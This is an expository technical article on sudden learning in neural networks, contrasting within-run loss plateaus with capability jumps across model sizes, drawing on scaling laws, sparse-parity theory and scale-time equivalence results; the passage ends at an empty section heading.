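# Sudden learning during one training run and sudden capabilities across model sizes

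## Two kinds of suddenness

Abilities can appear suddenly in neural networks in two ways. During a single training run, a network's performance on a task may stay at the level of guessing for thousands of steps and then climb to near-perfect within a few hundred. Among fully trained networks of increasing size, the small ones may fail a task while the next larger one succeeds. Researchers use "emergence" and "phase transition" for both, which makes it easy to take evidence for one as evidence for the other, even though either can occur alone.

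### Training steps, loss and compute

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its size, written $N$, is the number of parameters it has. At each training step, the training program measures how wrong the network's predictions are on a batch of examples and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The measure of error is called the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

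A run is the training of one model from its first step to its last. Before the first step, a random number generator sets the initial parameters and usually the order of the data. The seed is the number that fixes those choices. Two models of the same size, trained on the same data but with different seeds, can learn the same thing at different times. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through a run, so that researchers can later test what the model could do at that step.

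Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a run consumes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it for the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Making a prediction costs about $2N$ operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again, which gives $6N$ per token of training text. With $B$ tokens in a batch and $S$ steps, the total is

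$$C \approx 6NBS.$$

So for a fixed architecture and batch size, compute is proportional to model size times the number of training steps. By this formula, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens uses about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations.

### The size-by-steps plane

In a plane with model size on the horizontal axis and training steps on the vertical axis, every checkpoint of every run is a point, and any measure of performance is a height above the plane. A training curve follows one vertical line, along which size is fixed and the number of steps varies. A training recipe also sets the training budget $T(N)$, the number of steps for which a model of size $N$ is trained. The models of different sizes produced by one recipe form a model series, and their scores at the end of training, plotted against size or compute, form its scaling curve. A scaling curve therefore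 includes only the final checkpoint of each run and omits all earlier ones.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of language models for studying changes both during training and across model sizes. The suite includes 154 checkpoints for each of eight sizes: one before training, ten in the first 512 steps and one after every thousand steps from then on. A scaling curve uses one checkpoint per size, so it includes only eight of the 1,232 available.

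For the overall loss on ordinary text, little is hidden in the points that a scaling curve leaves out. Kaplan and colleagues found that after a short initial phase a single formula fits the whole surface:

$$L \approx a\,N^{-0.076} + b\,S^{-0.76},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. (Strictly, $S$ here is the number of steps that training would need with very large batches.) One term shrinks with size and the other with steps, both smoothly, and the surface has no cliff in either direction. Kaplan and colleagues could even extrapolate the early part of a training curve to predict roughly the loss much later in the run.

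A skill is one separately learnable part of a task or of the training data, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence. The loss or accuracy on a skill may barely change for a long stretch of the run, which is a plateau, and then improve quickly, which is a within-run transition. The acquisition time $T^*(N)$ is the number of steps a model of size $N$ needs to learn the skill. If training stops before then, the finished model lacks the skill but would have learned it with more steps, so the skill is time-limited at that size. If no number of steps would suffice, the skill is capacity-limited. Both cases appear on a scaling curve as a low score at the end of the run, so only longer training can distinguish them.

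### Emergence as a fact about model size

The best-known claim about sudden abilities concerns model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes this as the definition used most in academic work. Taken literally, it says nothing about how sharply the ability appears as models grow. Wei and colleagues add that performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above random, so nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, on an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion.

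Such a rise between neighbouring models of a series is a jump across scale. If the models are far apart in size, their results can't show how steep the rise is. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) repeats a much-cited case in which accuracy on one benchmark was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The last two models differ in size by a factor of thirteen, and with no model trained in between, accuracy could have risen abruptly or gradually. Researchers also disagree about whether such jumps are real or come from the choice of metric.

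Training time is not part of this definition. Each point in Wei and colleagues' plots is a separate, finished model. Others use "emergence" for changes during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues define the "point of emergence" as the first training step at which a single model's most likely next token is the right one. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes understanding emergent abilities in general as phase transitions during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) allows emergence to be indexed by scale, training time, data diversity or anything else, as long as the author states which. That rule is reasonable, but when an author writes only that "the ability emerges suddenly", the reader cannot tell which index is meant.

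The horizontal axis is itself ambiguous, as Wei and colleagues point out. They plotted performance against training compute and, in an appendix, against the number of parameters, and the curves had similar shapes. They explain that most model families had scaled compute roughly in proportion to parameters. The formula for compute shows why the shapes must agree. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, $C$ is a constant times $N$, and on a logarithmic axis, switching from parameters to compute only shifts the curve sideways. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to model size, $C$ is a constant times $N^2$, and the switch also stretches the curve horizontally by a factor of two. A jump would appear in both plots in either case, so their similarity is not evidence about whether the extra parameters or the extra operations produced the ability.

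Comparing models whose parameters and training compute don't grow in proportion is more informative. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but used similar compute, which by the formula means about four times as many tokens. In Wei and colleagues' list, both rise above chance on parts of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, though Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion. The comparison is rough because the topics differ (26 in one case, 30 in the other), but it suggests that a threshold in parameters can change a lot with the number of training tokens.

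### Two recipes

Most model series follow one of two rules for the budget. Under the first, every size gets the same number of tokens, so $T(N)$ is a horizontal line across the plane. Biderman and colleagues followed this rule for Pythia, training all eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, with the same batch size and the data in the same order.

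Under the second rule, the number of tokens grows with model size, so $T(N)$ slopes upward. The rule comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of how best to use a fixed amount of compute. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the study found it best to raise size and tokens in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) applied the rule to seven models, also trained on the Pile.

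| Series | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (same tokens for every size) | 70 million parameters, 300 billion tokens, 143,000 steps | 12 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens, 143,000 steps |
| Cerebras-GPT (tokens grow with size) | 111 million parameters, 2.2 billion tokens, about 9,000 steps | 13 billion parameters, 257 billion tokens, about 135,000 steps |

The step counts for Cerebras-GPT come from dividing tokens by batch size. They grow only fifteenfold while the tokens grow more than a hundredfold, because the larger models also used larger batches. Pythia used a constant batch size, so its step counts are proportional to its token counts.

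The training recipe changes the scaling curve. Dey and colleagues tested the Pythia and Cerebras-GPT models on seven common-sense reasoning tasks without worked examples. Pythia averaged 51.3% at 2.8 billion parameters, while Cerebras-GPT, trained on about a sixth as many tokens, averaged 46.2% at 2.7 billion. At the largest sizes, the two series trained on nearly the same number of tokens and scored similarly: 56.2% for Pythia at 12 billion parameters and 57.0% for Cerebras-GPT at 13 billion. Over this range of sizes, Pythia gained about five points and Cerebras-GPT about eleven. The two series also differ in learning rates, batch sizes and architectural details, so the number of tokens may not explain the whole gap. But small models do score lower when trained on fewer tokens, so a recipe that increases training tokens with model size makes the scaling curve steeper.

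Both recipes are still in use. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* is part of Delphi, an open suite inspired by Pythia in which a recipe maps each compute budget to a model configuration. Delphi's largest run trains a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, close to the Chinchilla ratio. Companies that expect to serve a model to many users often train a small model far past that ratio, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. If such a model is compared with a larger one trained at the Chinchilla ratio, the two differ in recipe as well as size.

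### Plateaus and grokking

Within a run, too, two different things can look like sudden learning, and they show up in different losses. In a plateau, the training loss itself stays flat for a while. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 random bits and output 16 more, each showing whether the number of ones at three particular input positions was odd or even. Each output is a sparse parity, the standard example of a task that networks learn late and then quickly. The loss had long flat stretches and sharp drops, and each drop came when the model learned the right positions for one output bit. Around one such drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two of the model's attention heads, the components that select which inputs to use, went from spreading their weight almost evenly to concentrating it on the correct positions. Before the drop for a given output bit, the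 model could not produce that bit correctly even on its training data.

Grokking, by contrast, is generalisation that arrives well after the training loss has converged, as Berti and colleagues use the term. The network already gets its training examples right, but it does poorly on new ones until much later. A plot of training loss would not show the improvement, because the loss is already low.

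Grokking thus requires a gap between performance on training examples and on new ones, and that gap can arise only if training examples repeat. If every batch is fresh, the loss on a batch, measured before the update, is already a loss on new data, so the training and test curves coincide. Large language models are closer to this case. The standard Pythia models trained on 300 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens, so none completed a full pass, although the Pile contains many near-duplicates and some text did recur. A sudden improvement in a Pythia run is therefore more likely to be the end of a plateau than grokking in the strict sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* classes grokking and abrupt learning in transformers together as training-time phase transitions, which is right in that both occur during training rather than across model sizes.

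### Four combinations

A skill can appear suddenly or gradually along each axis, which gives four cases. The overall loss on ordinary text falls gradually along both, as the surface fitted by Kaplan and colleagues shows. A skill can also appear suddenly in each run without jumping across sizes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* discusses 34 transformers, and all those with more than one layer changed abruptly at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens and ended up with about the same ability to use earlier text, whatever their size. A skill can improve gradually in each run and still jump across sizes. This would happen if a task needed some minimum number of layers, as Wei and colleagues suggest for multi-step reasoning, so that shallow models failed however long they trained and deeper ones improved bit by bit. Finally, a skill can be sudden along both axes, for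 instance when the small models in a series run out of training steps on the plateau and the larger ones leave it in time.

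## Why a sparse parity is learned late and then quickly

### The parity problem

In a parity problem, the input is a string of $n$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$. Only $k$ of the $n$ positions are relevant, and the network isn't told which. The label is the product of the bits at those positions, so it is $+1$ if an even number of them are $-1$, and $-1$ otherwise. The parity is sparse when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. The network is trained on random strings with their labels, and it has to find the relevant positions to predict the labels of new strings. For example, if $n=6$ and positions 1, 3 and 4 are relevant, the string $(+1,-1,-1,+1,+1,-1)$ has the label $(+1)(-1)(+1)=-1$.

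Suppose a learner guesses positions 1, 3 and 5, and only position 5 is wrong. Flipping bit 5 of any string changes the learner's prediction but not the label. The strings therefore form pairs that differ only in bit 5, and the guess is right for one string in each pair, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. The same argument applies to every wrong guess of $k$ positions, including one with no correct position, because such a guess must contain at least one irrelevant position. In symbols, if $\chi_S(x)$ is the product of the bits of $x$ at the positions in the set $S$, the average of $\chi_S(x)\,\chi_{S'}(x)$ over random strings is 1 when $S=S'$ and 0 otherwise. So a learner who tests one guess after another can't tell from a wrong guess's accuracy how many of its positions are right.

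With $n=50$ and $k=3$ there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, and since each label carries at most one bit of information, about 15 examples could be enough to single out the right set. If the labels contain no errors, a computer can also find the set quickly by Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations. The difficulty arises because gradient descent, the usual training method, uses an average over a batch of examples at each step. Theorists model such learners with statistical queries, in which the learner asks for the average of some function of the string and its label and receives the answer with an error of up to $\tau$. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the number of queries divided by $\tau^2$ must then grow at least in proportion to $n^k$. Such a learner can't do much better than go through all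 the sets of $k$ positions.

### Training curves on small parities

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this problem, with fresh random strings at every step. Some were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the input bits and applies a fixed function to it, called the activation. Others had a single neuron with an unusual activation, such as a sine wave, and one type, the PolyNet, multiplied $k$ weighted sums together. For every combination of $n=10$, 20 or 30, $k=2$, 3 or 4, and a batch size between 1 and 1,024, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the four learning rates tried. That is a low success rate, but most configurations did much better with larger batches. Transformers also learned the task, but less reliably, and they needed batches of at least 16.

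In almost all of these runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. The number of steps before success grew roughly as a power of $n$ that increased with $k$, which Barak and colleagues write as $n^{O(k)}$. This pattern comes from small problems, and the exponent increased at larger $n$ with a constant learning rate. Since every batch was new, these are plateaus and not grokking. Barak and colleagues also produced grokking by training on a small fixed set of strings with weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step.

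The distribution of success times can rule out random search as the explanation. The learning curve and step counts alone can't, because a random search through sets of $k$ positions would also produce a flat curve and then a sudden success, after about $n^k$ tries. If each step were an independent try, about 1% of runs, or ten thousand in a million, would succeed within the first hundredth of the average time. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start. They also found that runs with the same initial weights but different batches finished at similar times, while finishing times varied a lot between different initial weights. A random search driven by batch noise would show the opposite pattern. Very wide networks, which would amount to many searches in parallel, also didn't finish in proportionately less time.

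Barak and colleagues could also rule out Gaussian elimination, which fails when some labels are wrong. They flipped 49% of the labels at random, and a network with 100 neurons still learned a parity with $n=50$ and $k=3$, although it took many more steps.

### The signal in the gradient

The gradient contains information about the relevant positions even though wrong guesses do not. A neuron with the ReLU activation outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise. Barak and colleagues use a simple loss, the negative of the product of the label $y$ and the output. If all the neuron's weights equal 1, the gradient for weight $i$ is, apart from its sign, the average of $y\,x_i$ over all strings, where $x_i$ is the bit at position $i$ and strings that leave the neuron inactive count as zero.

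If position $i$ is relevant, $x_i$ already appears in the product $y$. Multiplying by it again cancels it, since $x_i^2=1$, and leaves a parity of $k-1$ bits. If position $i$ is irrelevant, multiplying by $x_i$ adds a bit and gives a parity of $k+1$ bits. Each component of the gradient therefore measures how strongly the neuron's activity correlates with a parity one bit smaller or larger than the target. With equal weights, the neuron is active when most bits are $+1$, so its activity is a majority vote over all $n$ positions. This vote correlates weakly with many parities, and more strongly with small ones than with large ones.

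Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. Let $h(x)$ be 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat h(A)$ be the average of $h(x)\,\chi_A(x)$ over random strings. The function $h$ has a gap of size $\gamma$ at $S$ if

$$|\hat h(S^-)| \;\ge\; |\hat h(S^+)| + \gamma$$

for every set $S^-$ that drops one position from $S$ and every set $S^+$ that adds one. For the majority vote, $\gamma$ is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. An average over $m$ examples has a random error of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, so detecting the gap takes roughly $1/\gamma^2$, or $n^{k-1}$, examples.

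With $n=51$ and $k=4$, the exact formula for the majority vote gives an average gradient of about 0.0011 on each relevant weight and 0.00007 on each irrelevant one. A single example contributes $+1$, $-1$ or 0, so the noise dominates. Averaging over about 380,000 examples brings it down to the size of the signal, which at a batch size of 32 takes about 12,000 steps if the weights stay close to their initial values. Over many small steps the same averaging happens in the weights themselves. The push on a relevant weight adds up in proportion to the number of steps $t$, while the random pushes partly cancel and add up only as $\sqrt{t}$, so the signal eventually wins. (For odd $k$ the majority vote gives no signal, because its correlation with every parity of an even number of bits is zero. The neuron then needs a bias, a constant added to its weighted sum.)

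Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network learns the parity this way, but only for even $k$, initial weights of $\pm1$ and batches of order $n^k$ examples. With batches that large, the relevant positions stand out after a single step, so the proof does not cover the long plateaus seen in the experiments, where training worked even with one example per batch. For other initial weights and activations, they computed the gaps numerically on small problems and found many comparable to the majority vote's gap.

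### Why the improvement is fast

Once the relevant weights have begun to grow, something must make the final improvement so much quicker than the wait. Barak and colleagues could calculate this exactly for a simplified network, the disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the $n$ positions into $k$ equal groups and outputs the product of $k$ weighted sums, one for each group, and the problem is set so that every group contains exactly one relevant position. They analysed gradient flow, an idealised form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, under the same simple loss as before. The gradient on every irrelevant weight is then zero. For the relevant weight in each group, the rate of growth equals the product of the relevant weights in the other $k-1$ groups. If all of them start at 1 they stay equal, and their common value $w$ obeys

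$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^{k-1},\qquad w(t)=\bigl(1-(k-2)\,t\bigr)^{-1/(k-2)}\quad\text{for } k\ge 3.$$

The larger the weights are, the faster they grow. For $k>2$ they become infinite at time $t=1/(k-2)$, and growing by a factor $b$ from their initial size takes a fraction $1-b^{-(k-2)}$ of that time. The first tenfold increase therefore takes 90% of the time for $k=3$ and 99% for $k=4$. For $k=2$ the equation gives exponential growth, so every tenfold increase takes equally long and the weights never become infinite.

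Accuracy depends on how large $w$ is compared with the irrelevant weights. With 100 positions per group, the other 99 bits, each with a weight of 1, add up to a random number, typically about 10 in size. While $w$ is much smaller than 10, this random number usually determines the sign of the group's sum. The output is right only when an even number of groups have the wrong sign, so small error rates in each group combine to bring accuracy near 50%. The table gives the results for $n/k=100$.

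| Relevant weight $w$ | Time used, $k=3$ | Accuracy, $k=3$ | Time used, $k=4$ | Accuracy, $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50.2% | 75% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 75% | 51.5% | 94% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 66% | 99% | 61% |
| 20 | 95% | 94% | 99.75% | 92% |

Barak and colleagues prove the general result. After the error first falls below 49%, the share of the run that remains before the error reaches zero is at most of order $(n/k)^{1-k/2}$. For $n/k=100$, that is 10% for $k=3$ and 1% for $k=4$, up to constants that are not small. In the case in the table, the error crosses 49% when $w$ reaches 3 for $k=3$, with a third of the run left, and when $w$ reaches 5 for $k=4$, with 4% left. The share shrinks as the string gets longer, so for long strings the plateau takes up nearly the whole run.

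Gradient flow has no noise, so this plateau comes entirely from slow initial growth, whereas the ReLU neuron has a plateau because the network has to average away noise. With a large enough batch, the ReLU neuron's relevant positions show up in one step. Both effects can occur in ordinary training. Barak and colleagues also prove that training the disjoint-PolyNet with noisy batches of any size succeeds within a number of steps of order $(n/k)^{2k-1}$ up to logarithmic factors.

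The paper opens with abilities that language models show only above a critical size, but the theorem compares two moments in the training of a single network, whose number of weights stays the same. The training-curve experiments also kept each network's size fixed throughout its run. The sudden fall in error therefore happens within one run, and by itself it doesn't show whether a larger network would succeed where a smaller one fails.

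### Measuring progress during the plateau

If the relevant weights grow throughout the plateau, a researcher who looks inside the network should be able to see it. Barak and colleagues plotted the weights of a single neuron during training and found that the relevant ones pulled away from the rest while the loss was still flat. The loss began to fall only when they had become larger than all the irrelevant ones. A second measurement doesn't require knowing which positions are relevant. It is the largest change in any weight since the start of training,

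$$\rho_t=\max_i\,|w_{t,i}-w_{0,i}|.$$

Under pure noise, $\rho_t$ would grow roughly like $\sqrt{t}$, and a steady signal makes it grow faster. On real labels, its growth was clearly different from its growth on noise, even when loss and accuracy showed no sign of learning.

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any quantity computed from the state of training that helps predict how much time remains. They note that this definition is easy to satisfy, because even the step number is a progress measure for a program that tries all the sets in a fixed order. Finding a progress measure is evidence against a search with no memory, but it does not show that the measured quantity causes the eventual success.

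An intervention can test that. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 random numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17, again with fresh batches throughout. The network soon learned the first output, which is a copy of the first input, but the loss then barely fell between about steps 50 and 150. During those steps, the share of attention on the positions needed for each output was already rising, and over the whole run it went from near 0 to near 0.8. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start of training, the network learned sooner. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau much longer. Giving a new network the final attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) of a trained one removed the plateau, but copying the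 final weights of the later layers did not help. In this task, at least, the loss plateaus because the network is slow to learn where to attend.

Whether a plateau hides progress depends on the network and the training recipe as well as on the task. When Barak and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 1,000 neurons and the activation $z^k$ on parities with large batches, the error fell steadily from the beginning. ReLU networks of the same width had plateaus at every batch size.

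### What sets the length of the plateau

Later theory explains why some targets have much shorter plateaus than others with the same number of relevant bits. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) studied networks that learn sums of parities from one fresh example per step. To learn the product $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, a network has to find four positions at once, which takes about $n^3$ steps. The sum $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ depends on the same four positions but takes only about $n$ steps. The network can find $x_1$ first because that bit alone correlates with the target. The term $x_1x_2$ then makes the second position easy to find, and the later terms do the same for the third and fourth. With $n=100$, the product takes about a million steps and the sum about a hundred, up to constants and logarithms.

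Abbe and colleagues define the leap of a target as the largest number of new positions that a network has to find together when it learns the terms in the best possible order. They conjecture that the number of training steps grows as $n^{L-1}$ for a leap $L$ of at least 2 and as $n$ for a leap of 1. They tested this with $n=100$ on a sum of four products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, where each product includes all the bits of the previous one. The test error fell in stages separated by plateaus. The network took about $n$, $n^3$, $n^3$ and $n^4$ steps to find the groups of 1, 4, 4 and 5 new positions.

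Their proof covers only a class of functions of normally distributed inputs, two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. The lower limit of about $n^{k-1}$ steps for a pure parity is also only partly proved. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes it as a conjecture for ordinary fully connected networks of bounded width and depth, which has been proved only under specific assumptions about the training noise. If the theory carries over to other tasks, a pure parity is the extreme case, because the loss doesn't fall until the network has found the whole set. A skill whose parts are useful for prediction on their own should have a shorter plateau.

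The length of a plateau in steps also depends on the batch size. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, analysed sign gradient descent, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Their version ignores very small gradients. With batches of about $n^{k-1}$ examples, a two-layer network whose width does not depend on $n$ learns the parity in a number of steps of order $k\log n$. For $n=100$ and $k=4$ that is about 18 steps, up to constants, while training on one example at a time would take about a million. Both procedures need about $n^{k-1}$ examples in total, up to constants and logarithms, so the number of examples is a steadier measure of difficulty than the number of steps. The number of examples needed can still change with the network. In the idealised model of Singh,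 De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, a more varied set of neurons can make up for fewer examples.

The acquisition time $T^*(N)$, counted in steps, therefore depends on both model size and batch size. In Cerebras-GPT the larger models trained with larger batches, so a skill that needed the same number of tokens at every model size would take fewer steps in the larger models.

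## How model size changes the length of the plateau

The acquisition time $T^*(N)$ counts training steps, but each step takes more compute in a larger model. The formula for compute gives about $6NB\,T^*(N)$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters and batch size $B$ to learn a skill. A model ten times larger therefore uses ten times the compute if it needs the same number of steps, and the same compute if it needs a tenth as many.

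There is evidence for four relationships between $T^*$ and $N$. The acquisition time can level off, so that all networks beyond a certain size need about the same number of steps. It can fall as $c/N$ for some constant $c$. It can depend on size and data together, so that a large network learns from a dataset on which a small one fails. And it can be infinite below a minimum size. Most of the evidence comes from small networks in which researchers varied the width (the number of neurons in a hidden layer) but not the number of layers. In a two-layer network that reads $n$ bits, each neuron adds $n+2$ parameters, so $N$ is proportional to the width.

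### Wide networks stop getting faster

Barak and colleagues trained two-layer networks on parities with three relevant positions among 30, 40 or 50, at widths from one neuron to three million. With 40 positions, the widest network has about 126 million parameters. They ran each setting 1,000 times with fresh batches of 128 examples and the same learning rate throughout. Adding neurons at first reduced the number of steps needed to learn the parity, mainly by making very slow runs rarer, but at large widths the number stopped falling.

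A random search would have behaved differently. Suppose that each neuron tried one random set of three positions per step. For $n=40$ there are 9,880 such sets, so a single neuron would need 9,880 steps on average. With $r$ neurons, the chance that at least one of them succeeds in a given step is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{9880}\right)^r\approx \frac{r}{9880}\quad\text{for small } r,$$

so 100 neurons would need about 99 steps, and three million would almost certainly succeed on the first.

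The networks in the experiment find the positions by adding up a weak gradient signal over many steps. While the output is still small, each neuron's weights change almost independently of the other neurons, so a second neuron with an equally strong signal takes just as long. Extra neurons can still help if some happen to be faster, and how much they help depends on how the finishing times are spread. If the times followed a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 steps and a standard deviation of 100, the fastest of 100 neurons would take about 750 steps and the fastest of a million about 510. If they followed the distribution of a random search with the same mean, the fastest of 100 would take about 10 steps. Barak and colleagues' million trials contained no successes near the start, so they expected little gain from running many copies in parallel.

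Their proof for even $k$ gives another reason for the levelling off. A neuron is useful if its $k$ relevant weights all start with the same sign and its bias takes one of $k$ particular values, and the network needs a useful neuron for each of those values. With probability $1-\delta$, a width of $k\,2^k\ln(k/\delta)$ is enough, which for $k=4$ and $\delta=0.01$ is about 380 neurons. This width does not depend on the string length $n$. Once a network has enough useful neurons, more of them mostly duplicate what it already has.

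Theoretical results for other tasks also show a limited gain. *Escaping mediocrity* (2023) analyses two-layer networks that learn from one fresh example per step, and finds that even an infinitely wide network leaves the plateau at most six times as fast as a single neuron. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, and finds that the plateau is only modestly shorter when the learner has more neurons than the teacher.

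Increasing width can lengthen the plateau instead of shortening it, depending on how the initial weights are set. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) compares four-layer networks without activation functions at widths of 10, 100 and 1,000. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is not at a minimum, and a network that starts close to it takes a long time to leave. With fairly large starting weights, the networks of width 100 and 1,000 had no plateau. With smaller ones, both had plateaus of the same length. When the starting weights shrank even faster with width, the wider networks had longer plateaus because they started closer to the saddle.

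### Size multiplied by time

Boopathy and Fiete (2024), in *Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence*, argue that size and training time are interchangeable, so a network with twice the parameters needs half the time. Their theorem starts from a large model with parameters $\beta$, whose output depends only on a few combinations of them, $\alpha=K\beta$, where $K$ is a fixed matrix. A smaller model can adjust only $N$ numbers $\theta$, which move the large model's parameters along random directions:

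$$\beta=\beta_0+R\theta,$$

where the entries of $R$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Under gradient flow with learning rate $\eta$ and loss $L$, this gives

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=-\eta\,K R R^{\top}K^{\top}\nabla L(\alpha)\;\approx\;-\eta N\,K K^{\top}\nabla L(\alpha).$$

The approximation works because $RR^{\top}$ is on average $N$ times the identity matrix. Let $A_s$ be the solution at time $s$ of the same equation without the factor $N$. Then $\alpha_t\approx A_{Nt}$, so progress depends on the product $Nt$, and extra parameters act like a higher learning rate.

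Boopathy and Fiete also bound the error of the approximation. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

$$\|\alpha_t-A_{Nt}\|\;\le\;\frac{c\,\ell}{h\sqrt{N\epsilon}}\left(e^{\eta h\kappa Nt}-1\right),$$

where $\ell$ limits the slope of the loss, $h$ limits how fast the slope changes, $\kappa$ is the size of $KK^{\top}$ and $c$ depends only on $K$. For a fixed amount of progress $Nt$, the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so four times the parameters halve it. It also grows exponentially with progress. When the exponent reaches 10, the bracket is about 22,000, and $N$ has to be around 500 million before $\sqrt N$ cancels it. The guarantee is therefore useful early in training or for very large models, and weak for a small network late in its run.

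The theorem rests on several assumptions. The number of adjustable parameters must exceed the number of combinations that matter, so no model in the comparison is too small for the task. Training must follow gradient flow, which has no batch noise, so the theorem does not cover plateaus that come from noise, such as the ReLU neuron's plateau on a parity. Each parameter's effect on the output must not shrink as the model grows. The theorem also treats a small network as a random slice of a large one. Boopathy and Fiete defend this by arguing that a large network contains the smaller ones, but an actual small network is a particular slice, with the extra weights set to zero.

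They first tested the prediction on a linear model with 1,000 parameters, varying how many were adjustable. The number of iterations needed to reach a given loss fell in proportion as that number rose. They then trained six-layer fully connected networks and seven-layer convolutional networks on three sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN). The widest networks had 100 times as many neurons per layer as the narrowest, and the training sets ranged from 100 to 50,000 images. For each network they recorded how many epochs, or passes over the training set, it took for the squared error on new images to fall below 0.09. If the ten classes are coded as zeros and ones, 0.09 is exactly the error of a network that outputs 0.1 for every class. The measurement therefore shows when a network first does better than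 guessing, which is close to the end of a plateau.

With plain gradient descent, the number of epochs fell nearly in proportion to the increase in model size on all three datasets, with size measured as the cube root of the number of parameters. Boopathy and Fiete call this cube root the effective parameter count, meaning the number of training examples that the network can fit. Their argument for it is heuristic. A network of width $m$ has about $m^2$ weights per layer and needs to encode about $mn$ numbers to fit $n$ examples, so its training error should depend on $n/m$. If the network also behaves like an average of $m^2$ small independent models, its squared error should shrink as $1/m^2$, which makes it about $n^2/m^2$. They match this to $n^2/p^3$, a general form for the error near the point where a model with effective parameter count $p$ can just fit its data. This gives $p=m^{2/3}$,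 the cube root of $m^2$.

In ordinary parameters, the measured relationship is therefore closer to $T^*\propto N^{-1/3}$ than to $1/N$. Cutting the number of epochs to a tenth takes 1,000 times the parameters, or about 32 times the width. The compute needed before the skill appears grows as $N^{2/3}$, so a larger network leaves the plateau in fewer epochs but uses more compute. The correction also weakens the link to the theorem, in which $N$ counts adjustable parameters and there is no cube root. The experiments support a regular relationship in which larger networks learn the skill in fewer epochs, but the exponent comes from a separate argument about how many examples a network can fit.

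Boopathy and Fiete also used the rule to predict the error of a network of effective size $p_1$ after $t_1$ epochs. They looked up the error of a smaller network of size $p_0$ after $(p_1/p_0)\,t_1$ epochs. On MNIST, the errors of small networks trained for up to 100 epochs closely predicted those of larger ones, including the size at which networks began to do better than guessing. A small mismatch remained, which Boopathy and Fiete think adjusting the rule to each dataset and model could remove.

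The rule failed when they trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each parameter during training. The number of epochs first fell and then rose as the networks grew. Their untested explanation is that Adam in effect uses a smaller learning rate in very large networks. That would fit the theorem, where $\eta$ and $N$ appear only as a product, so the speed-up disappears if $\eta$ falls as fast as $N$ rises. They did not test language models, so their suggestion that small language models trained for longer might match large ones is a guess.

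### Width in place of data or luck

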